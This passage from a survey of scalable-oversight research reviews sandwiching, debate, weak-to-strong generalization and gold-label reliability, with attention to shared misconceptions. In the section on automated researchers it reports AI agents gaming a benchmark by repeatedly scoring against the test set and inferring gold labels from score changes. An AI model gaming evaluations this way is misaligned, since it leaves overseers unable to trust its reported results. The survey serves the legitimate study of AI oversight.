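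The baseline also gets harder to beat as models improve. Let m be the model's accuracy, a the share of its correct answers that raters accept, and c the share of its wrong answers that raters put right. The raters' accuracy is then

m·a + (1 − m)·c,

which is higher than m only if (1 − m)·c is greater than m·(1 − a). In words, raters have to fix more answers than they spoil. If they wrongly reject 5% of the correct answers of a model that is right 75% of the time, they need to fix more than 15% of its errors. If the model is right 95% of the time, they need to fix more than 95% of them.

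### Research that made raters surer of wrong answers

Recchia and colleagues also ran their own experiments. In a preliminary one, 192 people chatted with GPT-3.5 about difficult questions with two possible answers. The model alone was right 75% of the time, while people whose only help was the chat were right 69% of the time, so they would have been more accurate if they had accepted all of the model's answers.

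The main experiment gave people more time and better resources. The team recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who each answered 48 two-choice questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants first gave the probability that each answer was correct. They then read an answer and explanation by GPT-4, knowing that GPT-4 was usually but not always right, and gave their probabilities again. After about 20 minutes of online research, without AI tools, they gave their final probabilities. About half also had a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research.

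GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions, so someone who did no research and always accepted its answer would have scored 75%, the deference baseline. Participants did no better after around 16 hours of research each, averaging 73% with the research guide and 74% without it.

On average, doing research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer, even on the 12 questions where it was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research had some value. But someone who weighs evidence well should, on average, become less confident in false claims as they see more evidence. Many participants seem to have treated finding nothing against GPT-4's answer as support for it. One participant who couldn't settle a legal question leaned towards GPT-4's answer because "more often than not, AI is correct".

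These questions were hard to research without training. For the items GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of the questions in its guides were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. The sample was also small, with twelve wrong answers across four specialised fields, and people might do better on ordinary facts they can look up in a minute.

The result still matters for shared misconceptions, because here the false belief came from the model. Raters who start out undecided and all read the same persuasive wrong answer may all come to believe it. Assistance could then create a shared misconception, and adding more raters wouldn't help.

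### Asking people only when the model is unsure

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind found a way for people to help a model that was more accurate than they were. The task was to decide whether each of 1,918 sentences from Gemini models' answers to users was accurate. Careful human raters had supplied the gold labels, so any mistake they shared with the people in the experiment would count as a correct answer.

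The researchers built an AI fact-checker that splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, picks out quotations as evidence, explains its reasoning and gives a rating. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common rating. They measured confidence in that rating as the share of valid runs that agreed with it.

In the first round, 475 people recruited online checked the sentences using the web but not the AI. Individually they were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote of five or six ratings per sentence was right 80.6% of the time. The AI was right 87.7% of the time.

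The team combined the two by using the AI's rating when its confidence was above 0.62 and the majority vote of the human raters otherwise. This sent 280 of the 1,918 sentences to people. On those 280, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%, so accuracy over all the sentences rose from 87.7% with the AI alone to 89.3%. The team chose 0.62 because it was among the best thresholds on these same sentences, which slightly inflates the result, but a range of other thresholds also beat the AI alone.

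Next, the researchers tested whether the AI could help people with the sentences it was unsure about, showing different groups different parts of its output. People who saw both its reasoning and its ratings got 86% right on sentences the AI had judged correctly. On sentences it had judged wrongly, they did significantly worse than people who had no help. This over-reliance cancelled out the benefit.

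Showing only the search results and the quotations helped people most. Their accuracy rose from about 71% to 79% where the AI was right. Where it was wrong, their accuracy was 64%, about the same as without help. With this assistance and a majority vote, people were right on 84.5% of the uncertain sentences, which raised accuracy over the whole set to 91.3%.

The formula for the deference baseline shows why the choice of sentences mattered so much. Individual raters with the quotations agreed with 79% of the AI's correct ratings and gave the right rating in 64% of the cases where it was wrong. On sentences where the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, these rates give an accuracy of 73%, well above the deference baseline. If the raters had done equally well on all 1,918 sentences, where the AI was right 87.7% of the time, they would have scored 77%, which is worse than the AI alone.

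In a later round, people from the same pool had become better at the task and were individually 82.7% accurate without help. The quotations no longer made a detectable difference, and showing the AI's full output, including its ratings and confidence, made people less accurate.

Jain and colleagues' rule depends on the AI fact-checker having low confidence when it is wrong. If a false claim is so common on the web that the fact-checker accepts it in nearly every run, its confidence will be high and no person will see the sentence. If its confidence is low and the sentence does go to people, they may hold the same false belief. The team selected sentences by the fact-checker's confidence and didn't separate out those that most people got wrong, so the 91.3% doesn't show how well the method handles shared misconceptions.

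### Debate as a form of help

The quotations worked better than the ratings because people could check them and draw their own conclusions. Debate has a similar purpose. A rater who hears only one side may never learn what that side left out, so a second debater argues for the opposite answer.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used people in place of the strong model. They recruited 19 people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, to argue about QuALITY stories that the judge couldn't read. Each question had one right and one wrong answer. In a debate, two people who had read the story defended opposite answers and could reveal short quotations from it. In a consultancy, one person defended a randomly assigned answer, so the answer was wrong half the time.

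Judges chose the right answer in 84% of the debates and 74% of the consultancies, a barely statistically significant difference (p = 0.04, with 154 debates and 96 consultancies). Human consultants who had to defend the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. When GPT-4 did the arguing, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, no real difference. GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers and fooled the judge in only 13% of the consultancies where it had to defend one.

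Random assignment sets the deference baseline at 50%, much lower than it would be for a real model. If the consultant had been free to choose and was right 90% of the time, a judge who always agreed would have beaten the 84% accuracy in the debates. Michael and colleagues chose random assignment as a worst case in which the expert can't be trusted. Their result is good evidence that an opponent helps in that case, but it doesn't show whether debate improves on trusting a model that is usually right.

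Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested both situations with weaker language models in place of human judges. They used nine sets of questions, including reading comprehension, mathematics, science and TruthfulQA. On all nine, debate gave better results than consultancy in which the consultant's answer was assigned at random. Debate did not always beat a judge answering unaided. It helped when the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see, although the judge did better still when it could read the article itself. On text questions where everyone had the same information, debate significantly helped one of the two judges that were moderately weaker than the debaters, but made the weakest judge worse.

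The researchers then looked at open consultancy, where the consultant argues for the answer it would have chosen itself. Judges found the consultant about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. In debate, where there was also an opponent, judges rejected many more of the wrong answers, but also more of the right ones. Overall, debate was no more accurate than open consultancy on these questions, and it was less accurate with weaker judges.

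Two of the studies with human raters also included a short form of debate. In their preliminary experiment, Recchia and colleagues showed some people an argument for each answer, and those people were right 73% of the time, compared with 75% for the model alone. Jain and colleagues showed raters two versions of the fact-checker's output, one with arguments that the sentence was accurate and one with arguments that it wasn't. Raters didn't over-rely on either, but they did no better than people without help.

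*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for why debate helps only some of the time. In its version of debate, a strong model proposes an answer to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A critic, which is another copy of the same model, decides for itself whether the answer is correct and argues for its view. A weaker model then judges whether the answer is correct. The paper compares this setup with open consultancy, where the judge hears only from the proposer.

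The judges were scored on macro-F1, which penalises blind deference. The F1 score for a verdict combines how often that verdict is right with the share of answers deserving it that receive it, and macro-F1 averages the scores for "correct" and "incorrect". If 65% of the proposed answers are correct, a judge who accepts them all is 65% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 0.39, the average of 0.79 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect".

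Adding the critic raised macro-F1 by 14 to 16 points for three of five pairs of models, though with a simpler prompt the gain for one of the three fell to 7 points. In these three pairs, the critic was better than the judge alone at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The critic made no significant difference in the other two pairs, where it was no better than the judge, or hardly any better, and so had little to add. Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting wrong answers they would otherwise have accepted. Further rounds of argument after the critic's first message made no difference.

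The judge also had to check what the critic wrote. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the team's less technical account of the work, describes a case where the critic correctly pointed out that a program failed when its input was zero. The judge drew up a table of checks that wrongly showed the program treating zero as a special case, and rejected the objection.

The explanation is still tentative because it rests on five pairs. The three successful pairs had the most capable models, so something else about those models could be responsible. The evidence also comes from tasks where a judge can test an objection by working through the code or the puzzle. A judge who hears one model argue for Sydney and another for Canberra can't work out the capital of Australia by reasoning, and has to look it up or decide which model to believe.

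This evidence also doesn't show whether debate can change the mind of a judge who is already sure of something false, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia. In 91% of Michael and colleagues' debates, the judge began within five points of 50-50 because they hadn't read the story being debated. Studying the effect of prior beliefs needs a separate test, with judges whose false beliefs the researchers have measured beforehand.

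### When no expert stands above the model

A sandwich needs a top layer. If the model is better than the experts, their judgment can't establish whether the non-experts supervised it well.

GPQA, a benchmark of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, used to fit the design well. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people with or studying for a PhD in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% after adjusting for mistakes found later. Skilled people from outside the field got 34%, even with more than half an hour per question and full web access. Guessing would give 25%. When the benchmark came out, GPT-4 scored 39% on its hardest part, the 198-question GPQA Diamond.

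Current models score far above that. The highest score in Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* is 96.3%, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The top ten models on the leaderboard in Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) scored between 93% and 95.5% in September 2026. Vals AI has now archived the benchmark.

Artificial Analysis gives the experts' 65% as the human comparison for Diamond, but that figure comes from all 448 questions. Diamond contains only questions that both expert validators answered correctly and most non-experts answered incorrectly, so those validators scored 100% on it. A fresh group of experts would presumably score lower than that, through regression to the mean. The gap between 65% and 96.3% is therefore not an exact measure of the distance between experts and models, though models have clearly passed the typical expert on questions of this kind.

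Researchers can still mark answers against the GPQA key, but non-expert raters now have almost no room to score higher than they would by accepting every model answer. A model that scores 96.3% gets about seven of the 198 questions wrong. Raters who corrected all seven would still score lower than the model if they wrongly rejected more than seven of its correct answers. Some of the seven may also be errors in the key, which only an expert better than the model could determine.

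As models improve, researchers can keep the model's ability between the rater's and the expert's by using a weaker model or harder questions. They can also handicap the rater, as Bowman and colleagues did with a five-minute limit and Michael and colleagues did by hiding the story, or replace the expert with something more reliable, such as the automatic tests that Elasky and colleagues used for programs. Hiding information is the easiest of these methods, but it only produces raters who don't know the answer. To study raters who are confidently wrong, researchers need facts that people have already had the chance to form false beliefs about, and gold labels that don't depend on popular opinion.

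Most non-experts got each GPQA Diamond question wrong, but their answers may have been spread across its three wrong options. A question reflects a shared misconception only if the non-experts' individual answers favoured one wrong option over the right one.

### Labels that nobody trained on

Cotra's original proposal ends with a trained model, but most of the experiments that followed didn't train one on the raters' answers. Bowman and colleagues suggested that the answers people reached with the model's help could be used to improve it, but they kept the model fixed. Jain, Recchia, Michael, Kenton, Elasky and their colleagues likewise measured how accurate the judgments were, but didn't train a reward model or a policy on them. Elasky and colleagues warn that better labels don't guarantee a better policy.

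A reward model's chance of being more accurate than the assisted raters depends largely on whether their remaining mistakes are scattered or shared. The gain from voting roughly indicates which kind is more common. On MMLU, voting raised the accuracy of Bowman and colleagues' participants by 9 points when they worked alone but by less than 3 when they used the model. Participants using the model had less room for improvement, but four people who consult the same model may also pick up the same errors from it. On QuALITY, by contrast, voting raised accuracy by 1 point without the model and 9 with it. In Jain and colleagues' study, people who saw only the quotations were right 75% of the time individually and 84.5% by majority vote on the uncertain sentences, so many of their remaining mistakes were scattered.

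These figures suggest that a reward model trained on the QuALITY answers, or on the fact-checkers' ratings, would have a good chance of being more accurate than the average person who supplied them. A reward model trained on the MMLU answers seems less likely to manage this. Any of these reward models would probably still reproduce the mistakes that most of the assisted raters made.

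## Weak-to-strong studies on factual questions

Weak-to-strong experiments replace the human raters with a small language model and include the training step that most sandwiching studies left out. A small model can label thousands of questions in minutes, and researchers can choose how accurate it is, so they can repeat the experiment with many pairs of models. But its mistakes may be nothing like a person's.

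### The procedure

Burns and colleagues set out the procedure that most later studies follow. They first turn every dataset into questions with two possible answers. A multiple-choice question becomes several items, each consisting of the question and one candidate answer, and the model has to say whether that answer is correct. They keep equal numbers of right and wrong candidates, so guessing scores 50%. The experiment then has five steps:

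1. Split the training questions in half and fine-tune a small pretrained model on the gold labels for the first half. This model is the weak supervisor.
2. Have the supervisor label the second half. Its labels are probabilities, such as a 70% chance that the candidate answer is correct, so they include its doubts.
3. Fine-tune a large pretrained model on those labels. This model is the strong student.
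4. Fine-tune a second copy of the large model on gold labels. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling.
5. Test all three models on new questions with gold labels, and calculate PGR from their accuracies.

Lang, Huang and Li (2025) followed these steps in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* with SciQ, a set of simple science questions. Their supervisor was GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and their student was Qwen-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. The supervisor scored 64.7%, the student 77.9% and the ceiling 93.4%. The student, trained without gold labels, therefore closed nearly half of the gap, with a PGR of (77.9 − 64.7)/(93.4 − 64.7), or 0.46.

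### What the first study found

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which had about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. On 22 language tasks, students almost always beat their supervisors. With plain training on the supervisor's labels, PGR was above 0.2 even when the supervisor was far weaker than the student, and it was often above 0.5 for the largest students.

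Chess puzzles gave more mixed results. PGR was close to 0 with the smallest supervisors and could exceed 0.4 when supervisor and student were close in size. When the size gap was large, training in stages helped, with each model labelling puzzles for a slightly larger one.

Few of the 22 language tasks test factual knowledge. They include SciQ and OpenBookQA, both sets of science questions, but most cover subjects such as sentiment, grammar, ethics or the content of a passage. The team replaced the dataset names with numbers in its charts for confidentiality, so readers can't tell which results belong to SciQ. Separate figures for factual questions have to come from later studies, such as Lang, Huang and Li's.

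The students copied some of their supervisors' errors. With plain training, a student's rate of agreement with its supervisor was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. Unrelated errors would not produce this. If a supervisor is right 65% of the time and a student 78%, and their errors are unrelated, they will agree on only 58% of the questions.

Larger students copied fewer of the errors, although they had more capacity to learn them. One explanation is that smaller models' errors are hard for pretrained models to fit. The team's experiments with artificial errors also suggested that students gain more when errors are hard to imitate. This fits Li and Cai's example, in which a student's success depended on which of its supervisors' errors it could reproduce.

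A student that repeats an error may still hold better information internally. Burns and colleagues tested this with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. A probe trained with gold labels scored 72% on the original large model. After the model was fine-tuned on weak labels, a new probe trained with gold labels scored 78%, noticeably higher than the accuracy of the student's own answers. Training on flawed labels had made the right answers easier to read from the model's activations, even where the model didn't give them. Because the probe needed gold labels, this method could not recover those answers from a supervisor's labels alone.

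### The reward-modelling task

The study's third task was the closest to RLHF and had the worst results. Its data were the comparisons used to train ChatGPT's reward models. A small reward model learned from half of them and labelled the rest, and a larger reward model learned from those labels. PGR was usually about 0.1 and almost never above 0.2.

Extra training on the text of the replies, without preference labels, raised PGR by 0.1 to 0.2. Adding early stopping based on gold labels brought PGR to between 0.3 and 0.4, but that isn't possible where gold labels don't exist.

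The "ground truth" in this task is human preference rather than fact, as it was for Ouyang and colleagues' reward model, so the results don't show that reward models are bad at exceeding their raters' knowledge. If 60 in 100 labellers prefer the reply that names Sydney as Australia's capital, a reward model that ranks Canberra first will match only 40% of their labels. A student could therefore lose accuracy, and PGR, by ranking the correct answer first when most labellers share a misconception.

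The PGR of about 0.1 shows that the small model's labels were much worse than human labels for teaching a large model to predict human preferences. It doesn't show whether the large model is more factually accurate than the people whose preferences it predicts.

### The confidence loss

To make students less likely to copy their supervisors' mistakes, Burns and colleagues also rewarded them for being confident in their own answers. They called the extra term an auxiliary confidence loss. The full loss for one question is

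L = (1 − α) · CE(f, w) + α · CE(f, s).

Here f is the student's probability that the candidate answer is correct, w is the supervisor's probability, and s is the student's own verdict, rounded to 1 for "correct" or 0 for "incorrect". CE is the cross-entropy, a penalty that is smallest when f equals the second number in the brackets. The weight α sets how much the student's own verdict counts. The formula is equivalent to training the student towards a single target:

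target = (1 − α) · w + α · s.

Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the candidate answer is Canberra. The supervisor gives it a probability of 0.4 and the student gives it 0.8. Plain training pulls the student from 0.8 towards 0.4, which would change its answer from right to wrong. With α at 0.5, the target is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1, or 0.7, so the student becomes a little less sure but keeps its answer. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.85 and the student becomes surer.

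α starts at 0 and rises over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. Early in training, the student learns from the supervisor's labels what the task is. Once α has reached 0.5, the supervisor can no longer pull the target for a question across to the other side of 0.5, however sure it is. (The example rounds at 0.5. In the experiments the cut-off moved, so that half of each batch counted as "correct".) From then on, the loss mostly strengthens opinions the student already has.

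This works well if those opinions are right, but the loss is computed the same way when they are wrong. If the student had given Canberra a probability of 0.3, its verdict would have been 0 and, with α at 0.5, the target would have been 0.2. Training would then have made the student more confident that Canberra is wrong than either model was at the start.

On the language tasks, with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8, and students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes. For smaller students, it did slightly worse than plain training.

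Lang and colleagues tested the same loss on separate datasets, always with Qwen-14B as the student. BoolQ, the second dataset in the table, consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage the model can read.

| Dataset and supervisor | Supervisor | Student, plain training | Student, confidence loss | Strong ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ, GPT-2 | 64.7% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 93.4% |
| SciQ, Qwen-1.8B | 83.8% | 88.1% | 89.5% | 93.4% |
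| BoolQ, GPT-2 | 64.9% | 65.9% | 62.2% | 89.9% |
| BoolQ, Qwen-1.8B | 78.9% | 80.9% | 82.5% | 89.9% |

On SciQ, the loss raised PGR from 0.46 to 0.61 with the weaker supervisor and from 0.45 to 0.59 with the stronger one. On BoolQ with GPT-2 as the supervisor, the loss made the student less accurate than GPT-2. Training without the loss had barely helped in that case, so the student may have had few correct predictions of its own for the loss to reinforce.

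The SciQ results are good evidence that a model can learn to answer science questions better than its supervisor, but weak evidence about shared misconceptions. A supervisor that knew 29% of the answers and guessed the rest would score about 64.7%, the same as GPT-2. GPT-2's errors were probably not that random, but many must have come from ignorance. A person who is sure that Sydney is the capital of Australia, by contrast, gives the same wrong label every time.

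### Deciding whose answer to use

The confidence loss gives the student's answer the same weight on every question. Later methods try to estimate, for each question, whether the student or its weak supervisor is more likely to be right.

Lang and colleagues trained the student to predict whether it could answer a question correctly, using gold labels from other datasets. It gave a score of 99.6% to a question about which body system releases digestive enzymes, and 13.4% to one that offered "acid snow" as the name for what forms when nitrogen and sulfur oxides dissolve in rain. The student trained on its own answer when the score was above 80%, and otherwise on the supervisor's label, which the researchers had adjusted to fit the labels of similar questions. With GPT-2 as the supervisor, this student scored 83.3% on SciQ, about a point more than with the confidence loss, and 68.6% on BoolQ,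 where the confidence loss had failed.

In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) judge the supervisor's knowledge rather than the student's. A trust function is a small neural network that takes the supervisor's internal activations at the end of an answer and estimates the probability that the answer is right. The researchers trained it on questions with gold labels from MMLU, an exam benchmark. They then used it to score the supervisor's answers on five other sets of multiple-choice questions, including SciQ, OpenBookQA and an easier set of science exam questions. They trained the student only on the answers with the highest scores.

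Qwen3-0.6B, one of the two supervisors, averaged only 52.6% on the five test sets, but about 98% of the labels that the filter kept were right. For five of the eight supervisor-student pairs, training on the filtered labels gave results statistically indistinguishable from training on the same number of gold labels. The filtered labels did better for one pair and worse for two.

Filtering helped most when training on unfiltered labels lowered the model's accuracy. OLMo2-13B scored 65.4% on OpenBookQA before training and 54.2% after training on randomly selected labels from a supervisor that scored 33.4%. With filtered labels it reached 78.8%, close to the 80.0% with gold labels.

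These results also include the student's accuracy before any training, which the SciQ table above lacks. The figures below are for multiple-choice SciQ, with Qwen3-0.6B as the supervisor and Qwen3-14B as the student.

| | Accuracy | PGR | Share of the gain from gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 71.3% | 0 | – |
| Student before training | 93.0% | 0.88 | 0 |
| Student, random selection of weak labels | 94.7% | 0.94 | 0.55 |
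| Student, filtered weak labels | 95.0% | 0.96 | 0.65 |
| Student, gold labels | 96.1% | 1 | 1 |

The student would have had a PGR of 0.88 before it saw any labels, so Uzunoğlu and colleagues measure gains from the untrained student instead of from the supervisor (last column). By that measure, the weak labels produced a bit more than half the gain that gold labels would have. The difference between filtered and unfiltered labels is only 0.3 points here, too small to mean much.

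A filter can remove false labels, but it can't replace them with true ones. In chess, the trust function kept mostly easier puzzles. When Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models only on easy chess puzzles, with gold labels, the models improved overall but did no better than their zero-shot baseline on hard puzzles. Similarly, if a filter discarded every label naming Sydney as Australia's capital, the student would have to rely on what it had learned in pretraining. It would still answer correctly if it already tended to answer Canberra.

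This filter would be difficult to apply to people because researchers can't read a rater's internal activations. They would have to use signs such as stated confidence or response time. Those signs may well identify raters who are guessing, but someone with a false belief can be just as quick and sure as someone who is right. The filter also needs gold labels from a related subject, and if few of the labeled examples involve misconceptions, it will mostly learn to detect ignorance. Uzunoğlu and colleagues leave noisy human labels to future work.

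Another approach is to use the weak labels as examples of the task and ignore the facts in them. In *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024) wanted GPT-3.5 to answer questions in pirate style, using sample answers from a weaker model, Falcon-7B. When asked who played Billy the Kid in the film *The Left Handed Gun*, Falcon-7B got the style right but wrongly named John Wayne. The researchers then put some of Falcon-7B's other answers into GPT-3.5's prompt and asked the same question. GPT-3.5 kept the style and correctly named Paul Newman. They propose fine-tuning the strong model on these new answers, because training directly on Falcon-7B's would also teach it Falcon-7B's mistakes.

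The method works here because style and fact are easy to separate and because GPT-3.5 had already learned about the film. In a dataset of factual questions, however, the examples demonstrate only the answers. If most of the examples contained popular myths, the strong model might reasonably infer that the task was to repeat such myths.

### Automated researchers

In April 2026 Anthropic reported that it had used language models to search for better weak-to-strong methods. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) summarizes the project, and *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, gives the full account. The supervisor had half a billion parameters and the student had four billion. The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people preferred.

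Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing their findings. They reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

One of their methods, which reached 0.78, serves a similar purpose to the trust function but needs no gold labels. It prompts the untrained student to compare the same two replies several times, with different wordings and in both orders. It then uses the student's answers and the supervisor's confidence to estimate how likely the supervisor is to be wrong on each comparison, and corrects the labels before training.

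The 0.97 probably overstates how well the best method would do on fresh data. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they could fit their methods to the test set. Some trained with many random seeds and kept the best. Some worked out gold labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that gamed the task.

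The transfer tests are better evidence. The researchers applied the two best methods, with some tuning but no other changes, to judging whether mathematics answers and code were correct. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, where the best human-tuned result was about half as high. The second-best method had a PGR of 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on code. These tasks are closer to factual questions than chat preferences are, because a solution is right or wrong regardless of what people prefer.

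Wen and colleagues also tried the label-correcting method on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, again using chat preferences. Accuracy rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They think the method failed because the model's preferences were too weak when it had to choose between two replies with a single letter, and they suggest letting it reason first. They tried only one method, so this disappointing first attempt doesn't prove that such methods fail on large models.

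In one of the disqualified tricks, an agent found that the most common answer to each mathematics problem was usually correct, so it ignored the supervisor and had the student pick that answer. This worked because wrong answers in mathematics tend to differ from one another. On a set of popular myths, where many people share the same misconception, the same rule would choose the myth every time. Out-of-distribution tests might not reveal the problem. Wen and colleagues found that shortcuts on their mathematics and code data also worked on the harder questions they had set aside for such tests.

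### When supervisor and student know different things

Some supervisors help a student model much more than others. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, argue that much of this difference depends on whether the two models make different mistakes. A supervisor that is right and wrong on the same questions as the student cannot teach it anything new.

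They measure similarity as agreement beyond what the two accuracies would produce by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two models each answer 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 64% of the questions and both wrong on 4%, so they would agree on 68% by chance. If they agree on 84%, their similarity is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.5. The full measure also uses the probabilities each model assigns to its answers.

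Goel and colleagues trained 12 pairs of models with the confidence loss on 15 of the tasks that Burns and colleagues had used. Students gained more on tasks where they had been less similar to their supervisor before training, with a correlation of −0.85. Part of this correlation arises because similarity also varies with the difference in accuracy between the two models. When that difference is held constant, the correlation is −0.35, which would account for about an eighth of the remaining variation. Goel and colleagues note that they haven't shown that lower similarity causes the larger gains.

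Averaged over all runs, the students scored 75.1% before training, below their supervisors' 79.2%, and 82.5% after training on the supervisors' labels. With gold labels, they would have scored 86.3%. Unlike Qwen3-14B on SciQ, these students beat their supervisors only after training on the supervisors' labels.

To find the source of the improvement, Goel and colleagues divided the test questions by whether the supervisor and the gold-trained copy of the student got them right. Their averages imply that the supervisor was wrong and the gold-trained copy right on about 10% of the questions. The student answered 72% of these correctly, and it can't have learned those answers from the supervisor. On about 3% of the questions, the supervisor was right and the gold-trained copy wrong, and the student answered 42% of these correctly. Goel and colleagues attribute these correct answers to knowledge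 passed on by the supervisor. Some may be luck, because two training runs of the same model rarely give identical answers, and a second gold-trained copy would probably have got some of these questions right too.

Most of the answers on which the student outdid its supervisor came from knowledge the student already had, which the labels helped it use. This supports the elicitation view of training but also shows its limit. If pretraining left the student with the same false belief as its supervisor, neither can supply the right answer.

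That situation may become more common. Goel and colleagues compared 130 language models on two difficult benchmarks and found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different developers. When one strong model labels data for another, the two are therefore more likely to share errors than two weaker models would be.

Similarity also biases models that stand in for human raters. The researchers had nine models judge whether other models' written answers were correct, without access to the gold labels. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its much smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the smaller Qwen model scored only 41% on a multiple-choice version of the questions and the Llama model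 scored 51%. A reward model trained on such judgments could learn to prefer the judge's own mistakes.

### How small models differ from human raters

Burns and colleagues name two differences between their experiments and human supervision of a stronger model. Both probably make their results look better than they would with human supervisors.

These studies use small models in place of human raters, but small models' errors are unlike people's. A large language model is trained on an enormous amount of human writing, so it is already good at predicting what people think and say. It has had little or no comparable training in predicting a small model's answers. A student model could therefore imitate a human rater's mistakes much more easily than GPT-2's. The finding that larger students copy fewer errors might not hold for human errors, because a larger model is also better at predicting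 what people believe.

The second is that the pretraining text already contains human-level answers, very likely including answers to questions like those in SciQ. A student can beat its supervisor on such questions just by recalling what people have written. If models one day know things that no one has written down, that knowledge may be harder to draw out.

To check whether the effect depends on this kind of leakage, the team ran an experiment with images. The supervisor was AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that scored 56.6%. The student, built on a model called DINO that was trained on unlabelled images, scored 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, a PGR of 0.42. So a student can beat its supervisor without having seen human answers in pretraining. Factual questions differ from this image task, though, because a model can learn a fact like the capital of Australia only from something people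 wrote, not from unlabelled pictures.

Pretraining text also contains popular errors, so weak-to-strong studies could measure whether a student trained on labels that favour a popular false answer gives that answer or the true one. But none of the results above comes from TruthfulQA or any other collection of common misconceptions. Work on whether a weak model can pass on good behaviour has concentrated on other properties. *Generalizing Trust* (2025), for example, trains weak models for properties such as fairness, privacy and robustness, and tests whether strong models learn them from the weak models' labels.

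Burns and colleagues suggested checking this more directly by having third-grade children supervise the strongest models and seeing whether the results look similar. Children of eight or nine would make many scattered mistakes, but they would also share some false beliefs, and a large model has been trained on enough text about children to predict those beliefs fairly well.

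## Comparing reward models and trained policies with gold labels

How much a comparison with gold labels proves depends on where the labels came from, because some are only the opinions of other raters.

### Where gold labels come from

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) tested reward models on Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions with two replies to each. The task is to pick the more helpful and harmless reply, and the gold label is the majority choice of four people. A high score therefore shows agreement with those people's judgment rather than factual accuracy.

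*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) used language models instead of a crowd to judge accuracy. This benchmark for reward models includes 475 factuality questions from real users' chats, each with one accurate answer and three inaccurate ones. The researchers produced some of the inaccurate answers by telling models to insert subtle errors. Two language models then judged each answer separately, and the researchers kept a label only if the two agreed. The researchers also checked some examples by hand. The highest factuality score among the leading models in their results was 87%, compared with 25% for guessing. The paper compares reward models with one another but not with people, so the scores don't show whether any of them is more accurate than its raters.

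Agreement between two judges is good evidence that a label is correct only if the judges make different mistakes. Suppose each judge is right about 90% of the answers, and we keep only the labels they agree on. If their errors are unrelated, they will both be wrong about 1% of the answers and agree on 82%, so about one in 80 of the labels we keep will be wrong. If they share half their errors, they will both be wrong about 5% and agree on 90%, so one in 18 will be wrong. The second case is more realistic, since Goel and colleagues found that capable models tend to make similar mistakes. Some of those mistakes will be common misconceptions that both judges learned from similar text, and a reward model that scored those answers correctly would be marked wrong.

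Experts miss errors too. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in AI-written research reports in their own fields. The researchers already knew whether 143 of the claims were true, and had planted errors in 120 of those. The specialists judged only 60.8% of the 143 correctly. Because most of the 143 were false, this figure mainly measures how often specialists catch subtle errors.

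The specialists did much better as auditors. Over three further rounds, they reviewed the verdicts of increasingly capable AI fact-checkers wherever these disagreed with the existing label, and changed the label if the fact-checker had better evidence. This raised accuracy on the hidden claims to 90.9%. In the first of these rounds, the specialists corrected their mistakes on 22.4% of the hidden claims and abandoned a right answer because of the fact-checker on only 2.8%. On another 11.2%, both were wrong, and none of those labels improved. Auditing disagreements is therefore much better at finding one side's mistakes than mistakes that both sides share.

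Published benchmarks also contain labelling errors. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking benchmarks and found that 6.7% had the wrong label and another 9.1% were ambiguous. Correcting the wrong labels and removing the ambiguous examples moved one fact-checking model from second place to fifth. The true error rate may be higher, because Seo and colleagues inspected only examples where at least one of four language models disagreed with the label. If a model beats its raters by only a few points, errors like these could easily account for the difference.

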